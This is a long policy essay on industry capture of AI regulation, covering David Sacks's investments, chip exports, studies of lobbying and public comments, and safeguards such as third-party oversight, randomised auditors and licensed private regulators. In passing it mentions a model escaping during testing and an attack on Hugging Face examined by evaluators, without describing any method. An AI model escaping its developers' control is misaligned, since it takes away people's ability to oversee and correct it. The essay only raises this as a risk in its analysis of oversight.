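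Sacks and Craft divested more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally, according to Weiss (2025). Axios (2025) reported in June that he was also selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

Sacks still held 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, according to the New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), and 449 of them were in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver labelled only 11 of these 449 as AI interests and put the other 438 under software or hardware, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House reasoned that many of the software companies did not yet make significant use of AI in their main business, but accepted that many probably would.

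The White House said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99 per cent of the holdings that might raise a concern. This could be true even if the Times' count of 449 remaining investments is right, because the White House did not treat most of the software companies as a concern. The filings don't show how much the remaining stakes are worth.

Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, told NPR that the waivers were a "sham" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance, according to The Public's Radio. Sacks replied on his podcast that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, told the Times that the office had decided which kinds of AI investment he should sell.

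The clearest link between one of Sacks's policies and one of his investments is in crypto. He promoted a 2025 law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. Craft owned 7.8 per cent of BitGo, which provides services to stablecoin issuers and advertised that its service fitted the new rules perfectly. The stake would have been worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Hoffman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo.

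In AI, the links between officials' policy work and companies' gains are weaker. Sacks helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which promoted autonomous drones for the military, and he had a stake in Anduril, which makes them. Anduril won a $159 million Army contract two months later, but it was for night-vision goggles, and the company said its relationship with the Army predated the plan.

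Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counts 12 industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments among the council's 13 members. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

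Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against restrictions on AI, are senior executives at Sacks’ firm, Craft.

### Testing the Sacks case for capture

Exports of AI chips provide the best evidence about what Sacks did in office. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted permission to sell his chips around the world. He and Sacks had not met before Sacks joined the administration, but the Times' sources say they had formed a close bond by the spring of 2025. In meetings, Sacks repeated Huang's argument that America would beat China by spreading its technology as widely as possible. In May, Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. In July, he and Huang met Trump and asked him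 to lift the ban on sales to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

The first part of the three-part test is whether lifting the ban departed from a stated public interest. It looks like it did, since the government had restricted exports to keep advanced chips from strengthening China's economy and armed forces. Sacks argued that the ban helped China by sending business to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. If he was right, the sales served the government's original aim. The Revolving Door Project reported in July 2026 that China had so far stopped its companies from buying the chips, so the practical effect may also have been small.

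The second part is easy to show because Huang openly sought the change. There is also unusually good evidence of causation, since Trump made the decision with Huang in the room. But Hoffman said that Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people, and Nvidia said that its main contact on foreign sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Trump may also have been inclined to agree already. Even so, Nvidia's lobbying probably caused an appreciable part of the change. The decision therefore counts as corrosive capture if it harmed the public, and whether it did depends on a disputed judgement about how to compete with China.

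Nvidia had a powerful ally in the White House in Sacks, who might have been just as helpful if he had owned no investments. Hoffman said that none of Sacks's investments benefited from the Emirates deal, while the Revolving Door Project says Sacks held a stake in the company that makes Nvidia's chips.

The same problem arises with Trump's executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. NPR calls Sacks its architect and reports that the White House shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it. His persistence makes it more likely that someone from the industry played an appreciable part in causing the order. But Sacks was an investor who disliked regulation before he entered government, and Trump presumably knew that when he chose him. If Sacks would have written the same order after selling all his shares, then the order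 depended on Trump's choice of adviser rather than on the waivers.

The value of the remaining stakes and the dates of the sales would help settle whether money played a part. The case against Sacks would be stronger if he had held large stakes in companies that faced high costs under state AI laws. If those stakes were small, or the companies were exempt, his general outlook would be a better explanation.

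## What systematic studies of industry influence have found

David Sacks attracted attention because his position was unusual, so his case is a poor guide to how companies normally influence AI policy. Researchers have looked for wider patterns by interviewing experts, coding news reports and Senate hearings, and analysing thousands of comments sent to governments. Most of this work measures how companies try to influence policy, and very little of it checks the results.

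### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

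Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, a company might publish a safety framework that legislators then treat as their starting point. Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, or influence through the researchers whom officials consult, came up in 10, and information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones, came up in nine. The flood of information that Wagner described at the Environmental Protection Agency came up in only one.

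Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not think that American AI policy was captured. This was consistent with what they said about the industry, because they were describing its efforts, and in early 2024 there was hardly any American law on general-purpose AI for those efforts to have distorted. Few worried about the kind of capture that Stigler described. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those interviewees thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

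The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. The table may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. Wei and colleagues warn that the industry's methods may change over time, and they have changed since the study. Experts named donations and gifts as important in only four interviews, about 18 months before Leading the Future started raising money. They would probably rank election spending higher today. The concern about agenda-setting has held up better, since California later made the companies' own frameworks compulsory.

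### Counting mechanisms in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to catalogue the whole range of tactics. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The list includes lobbying, the revolving door, hyping a technology, playing the victim and disregarding existing laws.

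The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection of reports about capture that the experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two team members coded each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances, but the results differed greatly between the two sets of articles.

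| | Experts' collection (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common group of mechanisms, followed by evasion of the law. The coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 per cent of all articles and misinterpreting them in 14 per cent, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent) and that it is red tape (15 per cent), followed closely by appeals to the national interest.

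The coding was difficult. Before discussing their labels, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. One coder classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, a label the team later dropped. Another team could easily have reached a different total.

Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they also state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their numbers are best read with that limit in mind, because a news report of lobbying adds to the count whether the lobbying succeeded or failed. The failed campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, for example, would have produced plenty of instances. More reports of lobbying could mean that the industry is winning, or that it is losing and has to try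 harder.

Some items on the list need not involve influence on officials. A company may break the law by training a model on copyrighted books, for example, without anyone having captured a regulator. News coverage also favours visible events. Reuters can report a copyright lawsuit but not a private meeting it doesn't know about, so the low figure for lobbying in its articles doesn't mean lobbying is rare.

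The list is still useful to investigators, who might otherwise look only at registered lobbying. The Reuters counts could also serve as a baseline if someone applied the same coding to later years. But counting mechanisms can't establish capture without also checking what happened to the policy.

### What senators heard

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Sam Altman asked for licensing. It identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values by building it.

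The best evidence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, called curing cancer one of AI's productive uses, without Altman's qualification. On inevitability, Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had called for one.

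The order of events fits Leach's argument less well for the other two ideas. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing about AI that serves the Chinese Communist Party, and the start-up founder who warned against the Chinese approach testified at the fifth. The senators didn't get these ideas from those witnesses, though they may have picked them up from the industry elsewhere.

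Leach coded the hearings alone and gives representative quotations instead of counts, so a reader can't tell how often senators disagreed with the industry. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings. Leach describes ten of 16 participants as industry representatives but counts 21 witnesses in all, and lists Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known advocates of regulation, under both academia and the technology industry. The hearings show that legislators and companies shared some assumptions, such as that AI will bring large benefits. Cultural capture could explain this, but senators may also hold that belief because the evidence supports it.

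### Who gives regulators evidence

If companies control regulators by controlling what regulators know, the written comments that American agencies must consider might show some sign of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 substantial comments on them and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

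Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four, while a university or civil society group cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information.

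That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but Wagner's argument was about volume. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length, whereas what overloads an agency is the total number of pages it has to read. They also left out appendices and extra attachments, where a company might put a long technical study. And regulators depend on developers most for facts such as internal test results, which often have no published source to cite.

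Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, and government documents more than twice as often. A company can submit a short comment based on its own experience and leave the legal argument to its association, so the figures for companies alone understate what the industry as a whole supplies.

Tran and colleagues also looked at how often organisations cited their own work. Thirty-eight organisations (5 per cent of those examined) accounted for 55 per cent of self-citations. They were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Regulators may therefore hear too much from a few persistent organisations, but not all of these are companies.

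The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the 40 proposals have not led to regulation. The best comparisons for answering that question come from outside AI.

### Comparing requests with the final text

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its proposed and final versions. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

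This is much closer to a test of capture than a count of lobbying reports is, because it measures an outcome. It still covers only part of the definition, since a change that businesses wanted may have improved the rule. Other studies of rule-making, which Tran and colleagues review, are less clear about who wins. Early ones found little sign of disproportionate business influence. More recently, Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, which gave the agencies a record they could defend in court.

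Researchers have not yet reproduced Yackee and Yackee's comparison for a large set of AI rules, though they have some of the material. The White House received 10,068 comments before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments by author and outlook, and read 45 more closely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors wanted a national policy that would override state laws. Anthropic was unusual among the companies in asking for mandatory tests of models that might threaten national security. Civil society groups emphasized accountability and civil liberties more.

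The way Carvão and colleagues sorted the comments makes it hard to compare industry with everyone else. They attributed 16 comments to large technology companies, 249 to smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 to "civil society". The last group included private individuals and campaigners, but also JPMorgan Chase and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies.

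Carvão and colleagues wrote before the plan came out, so they could not compare it with the comments. IAPP's *AI in every home* later made part of that comparison and found that the plan's promise of faster permits for data centres and chip factories went further than commenters had suggested. Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* called the plan a handout to entrenched companies, but accepted that some of the experts' comments had reached the White House, including those on building up the evaluation of AI systems.

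The timing makes any match between the comments and the plan hard to interpret. In January 2025, before the consultation opened, Trump had ordered his officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. A company that asked for lighter regulation in March was asking for something the administration had already decided to pursue.

Governments may also ignore nearly everyone who writes to them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia and judged none of the three governments responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after its consultation closed, without changing the draft's structure or content. Australia did best, explaining how comments had led it to set up a temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno did not test whether businesses fared better than others. But if written comments rarely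 change anything, a company with influence probably uses it elsewhere, such as in private meetings.

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) used responses to the European Commission's consultations to compare what different groups wanted. Businesses worried less about AI's dangers than other groups and favoured laxer rules, especially in countries with strong AI industries, but almost all respondents supported some regulation. The responses don't show which groups got the rules they wanted.

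Officials sometimes remove the information needed to compare what companies requested with what changed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group whose advice informed SB 53, summarised more than 60 responses to its draft without attributing them to individuals or organisations. Companies, academics and non-profits each supplied at least a quarter of the responses, but readers can't tell which changes the companies asked for.

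### Industry money in research

Lobbying may matter less if companies have already influenced the research that officials rely on. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data about their own products and pay for much of the research. In most fields, scientists can collect data without the industry's permission.

The most thorough measurement of these ties is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 papers in leading scientific journals. Under the journals' own rules, 49 per cent of the papers had at least one author who should have disclosed recently working for, receiving funding from or collaborating with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20 per cent of the papers mentioned any such tie. Of the papers handled by an academic editor,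 about a third had an editor with the same kind of ties.

These figures measure how common the ties are, not whether they changed any results. The nearest evidence of influence is that papers with industry ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. A company hoping to direct attention towards its users' behaviour would want this pattern, but it could also arise because academics who study misinformation need the company's data more.

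The evidence of industry influence is better in medicine. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language technology research, cites reviews which found that studies paid for by drug companies tend to favour those companies. In nutrition, studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. Neither this paper nor Bak-Coleman and colleagues' makes the same comparison for AI safety research.

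Money can also change what officials read without changing any researcher's views. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described organisations supporting people whose sincere views already suited them. Suppose 50 researchers favour compulsory audits of AI models and 50 oppose them, and each writes one paper a year. If a company's grants allow 20 of the opponents to write two, there will be 70 papers against audits and 50 in favour each year. Every paper may be honest, yet an official who counts them will think most of the research is against audits.

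Disclosure of industry ties would at least warn officials. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a prominent proposal for science-based AI policy and found that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies, including Meta and several start-ups that future AI rules might affect. The proposal may still be right, but its readers needed to know about those ties.

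### Who gets quoted

Research on media capture also documents access better than effect. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times in which 67 per cent of the people quoted about AI represented technology companies and 6 per cent represented civil society. The newspaper also tended to call industry figures experts and their critics sceptics. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned sponsored articles and events that companies run jointly with news organisations.

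Journalists covering a new model will naturally quote the company that made it, so the imbalance doesn't prove that companies control the coverage. Some of the same interviewees thought parts of the press were strongly hostile to technology companies. If companies have captured the media, this has not made AI popular with American voters.

### A study that could find against capture

A better study would examine individual provisions, such as a reporting deadline or an audit requirement, instead of whole laws. California, New York, Congress and the EU have produced enough drafts of AI rules since 2023 to supply a few hundred provisions. For each one, the researchers would record how the text changed between drafts, who asked for each change, and when. Coders who did not know who had requested a change would then judge whether it served the lawmakers' original stated aims.

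The researchers would also need to know how often provisions become weaker when companies don't ask for it. Suppose companies ask legislators to weaken 100 provisions and 60 become weaker. If 50 out of 100 similar provisions became weaker without any request, lobbying would explain only about ten of the 60.

Finding similar provisions to compare is the hardest part, because companies choose which ones to lobby against. They may lobby most where they expect to win, or where they face the greatest threat. The best comparison would be between two states that considered the same provision, where companies lobbied against it in only one. Even then, a legislator might weaken a bill without being asked, after seeing what the super PACs did to Alex Bores. Interviews with the people who drafted the bills could partly check for this.

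To find out what companies had asked for, the researchers would need the companies' letters and suggested wording, notes of meetings, and correspondence with governors' offices, in addition to lobbying registers. Some of these documents can be obtained through freedom of information requests, as OpenAI's 2022 paper to the European Commission was.

The results would count against capture if legislators weakened provisions about as often when companies stayed silent as when they spoke up, if most of the changes companies won served lawmakers' stated aims, or if the records showed that drafters had usually decided on a change before any company asked for it.

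## Safeguards against capture and the evidence that they work

A study of that kind would take years, and governments are designing their oversight of AI now. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Each works against a particular kind of influence and has its own drawbacks. A ban on gifts, for example, doesn't stop an agency from accepting a developer's claims uncritically.

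### Expertise, money and jobs

The most direct protection against information capture is an agency with experts who can check a developer's claims. Such experts are expensive, but agencies can still hire them despite the pay gap with industry. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for private oversight but concedes that the American and British safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able people. However, CAISI's small part in the decision on Anthropic's models showed that an agency can have expertise without authority.

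An agency also needs money that neither the industry nor a hostile politician can easily take away. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips, as a warning. Both parties support the bureau's work, but Congress has not funded it well enough to do that work properly. Transformer reports that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make CAISI harder to abolish by writing its duties into law, but a House budget rule limits the funding to $20 million.

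A levy on developers would avoid the yearly argument over the agency's budget, but might make the agency too eager to please the companies that pay it. Von Knebel notes that fees from drug companies fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviewing, and associates this with faster approvals and more safety withdrawals afterwards. The fees came with review deadlines, which may have mattered more than who paid. A levy would be safer if the law fixed the amount and companies could not bargain for speed in return.

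Waiting periods before officials can join a company make favours harder to deliver, as Laffont and Tirole's model predicts. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later went to work in industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. But waiting periods also deter recruits who expect to need another job. A narrow ban, covering only companies whose products the official assessed, would usually deter fewer of them, but it would not help much at CAISI, where a tester may have assessed nearly every American frontier developer.

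Requiring officials to sell their shares removes a financial motive to favor a company, but it doesn't change how they view the industry. It may also deter engineers from joining the government if their wealth is in company shares they can't easily sell.

Publishing contacts and drafts makes private lobbying easier to trace. Peru's communications regulator and its energy and mining regulator each publish a table with every final decision, listing everyone who commented and why the regulator accepted or rejected each comment. A table like this for the EU's code of practice might have shown why the chairs moved discrimination to the weaker category of risks. These tables take staff time to produce, and companies may respond by phoning instead of writing. They also help people detect capture more than they prevent it.

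### A third party at the table

These measures still leave the regulator alone with the industry much of the time. The criminologist John Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. *Tripartism* (1991) and the 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, both by Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres, explain how a third party could be included.

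The analysis starts from John Scholz's game between a company that emits sulphur and the agency that regulates it. The company can look for the best way to reduce its pollution, or it can evade the rules. The agency can overlook technical violations, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. The table shows how much sulphur the company removes each year and what this costs it.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
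|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other does, the agency gets another 25 tons by being strict, and the company saves $1 million by evading. If they deal with each other only once, they will probably end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when they could have had 100 tons for $2 million. If they expect to meet again, each can cooperate for as long as the other does, because cheating would bring retaliation later.

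Repeated contact also makes capture easier. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they were less likely to prosecute if they regulated few companies, sent the same inspectors on each visit and had many staff from the industry. That could mean productive cooperation or capture. Rotating inspectors or requiring them to follow a rulebook makes both cooperation and capture less likely.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a captured agency as one that maximises (1 − α) × public benefit + α × company benefit, where α measures the degree of capture. If each ton removed is worth $60,000 to the public, being strict with a cooperative company gains the public $1.5 million and costs the company $2 million. An agency with α above about 0.43 will therefore be flexible, which is better overall. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture, though it would not count as capture under the three-part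 test. But being strict with a company that evades has the same gain and cost, so the same agency would also let that company cheat.

They therefore want a public interest group to watch for cheating while the agency stays free to be flexible. The group would have three rights:

1. to see all the information the regulator has;
2. to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company;
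3. to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Most Australian states have introduced something similar for workplace safety. Elected union representatives can accompany inspectors, attend the meetings that follow, and pursue a violation that the inspector ignores. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that companies could also capture a group with these powers, and they rely on rival groups that stand ready to expose the captured group and take its place. They also think legal rights are useless to a group that cannot afford experts. Canada's energy regulator deals with this by paying non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence for its hearings, according to von Knebel.

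The authors call their case for this system "purely theoretical". A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. This objection is serious in AI, where some campaigners and evaluators share donors with Anthropic. The group would also see dangerous technical details, so its staff might need security clearance. Even so, one well-funded group with access to the developers' papers would probably have had more influence on the EU's code than the hundreds of organisations that could not attend the developers' workshops.

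### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that a safeguard works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than taking the measurements would usually have cost.

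Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
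- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but rechecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The rechecks found no such cluster, which ruled out the explanation that the industry had got the regulator to set a limit it could only just meet.

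Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives, rather than their competence or character, explain much of the difference.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

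The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

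Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They cannot say how much each part contributed, although reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

### From factories to frontier models

An AI evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. Assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a pool should reduce this conflict, but evaluators also need access to models and records. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of the events around the Hugging Face attack, and different funding would not have changed that. The law would have to guarantee that access.

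Rechecking should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But when two teams disagree about a model, it is harder to tell which is right. Everyone measuring pollution in Gujarat used the same method, while two competent teams of AI evaluators may get different results because one tried harder to bring out a dangerous ability. This makes it difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman that might help, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could plant a fault in a model and see which evaluators find it.

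Random assignment works best with many auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and a newly assigned one would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

The biggest difference between the experiment and frontier AI is in penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10 per cent of the plants in the sample. CAISI cannot stop a release, so an honest report to it might change nothing.

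### Private overseers with a public licence

Several proposals would have the government license private organisations to oversee developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gave an early version, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Hadfield and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed it further. The government would decide what results the regulators must achieve and revoke the licence of any that failed. Each developer would have to choose a regulator and pay for its services, but could switch to another.

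Ball's version is voluntary. Private bodies would set safety standards and annually audit the developers that joined them. In return, people harmed when a user misused a certified developer's model could not sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing. It would still be a valuable privilege, and some victims would lose their right to compensation because of it.

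Legislators have begun to adopt parts of these ideas. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Under SB 813, California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors. According to Transformer, every frontier developer would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

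| | Who chooses the auditor or regulator | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, or the state by striking the auditor off |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant |
| Regulatory markets | The company | The company | The company by switching, or the government by revoking the licence |
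| Ball's framework | The developer | Private sources, perhaps including philanthropists | The developer by leaving, or the government by revoking the licence |

On all three questions, both AI proposals are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reform that worked. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop a company from looking for a lenient one, and the dishonest auditors in Gujarat were also licensed.

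Ball anticipates this problem. If the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax body. But suppose a lax body saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing that protection would cost the developer $500 million. If the chance of revocation is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is $10 million a year, so the developer still gains by choosing the lax body. The government might also hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits at once.

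Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge private regulators by results, but catastrophes are too rare for results alone to be enough. If a lax regulator's clients had a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year, they would have a 90 per cent chance of going five years without one. The government would therefore also have to examine how the regulator worked. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government needs enough expertise to judge private regulators and make the threat of losing a licence realistic, so it would still have to pay for experts under private oversight.

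A public body could keep several licensed auditors but assign them to AI developers itself and pay them from a levy. This would reduce the competition on price and method that Ball wants, but it would remove the easiest way for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

### A new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection in the technology industry. They object to how the Trump administration has regulated AI so far, imposing restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI and lifting them within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Such regulation also favors companies with friends in the White House.

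A smaller change would be to move CAISI out of NIST. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of whether to make CAISI a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency. They also quote the campaign group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices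 brokers adequately even with that supervision. An AI equivalent without a supervising agency would probably be weaker.

Ball objects to a single agency because it gives every lobby one place to apply pressure. AI companies would try to influence it, and so would lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. They might, for example, seek a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's answers. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. The risk of such lobbying is a good reason to give an agency a narrow mandate on safety, but Ramzanali and Lenhart's broad mandate also has an advantage, because an agency that deals with several industries is harder for any one of them to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite list this among the standard remedies. Splitting the work among many regulators can let companies choose the most lenient one,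 as American banks did with mortgage rules.

### Leaving less to capture

Another approach is to give officials less discretion, since an official who cannot grant or refuse a licence cannot trade one for favours. A law could instead require every developer above a certain size to report every incident of a defined kind. This protects against officials who are quietly lenient with a company, but not against companies that influence the definition. SB 53 has a fixed definition of a reportable incident, and the Hugging Face attack fell outside it. Fixed rules also go out of date. Ball notes that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were clearly at the frontier.

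Weak powers can also make cooperation less likely. *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, describes a group of Australian agencies that could close down a business or keep a product off the market but hardly ever did. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that companies cooperate more readily with an agency that can escalate from persuasion to severe penalties. Their data do not show whether these agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that never uses its powers may be captured. The third party's right to prosecute would help in that case, because it would not depend on the agency's willingness to act.

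### Close enough to know

Keeping frontier AI companies at a distance can leave the regulator ignorant. An official who avoided all contact with developers would have had little chance of spotting the Hugging Face attack, which even OpenAI says it learned about from outside the company. But an evaluator who works beside a developer's engineers for a year may come to trust them too much, as Kwak's work on bank regulators suggests.

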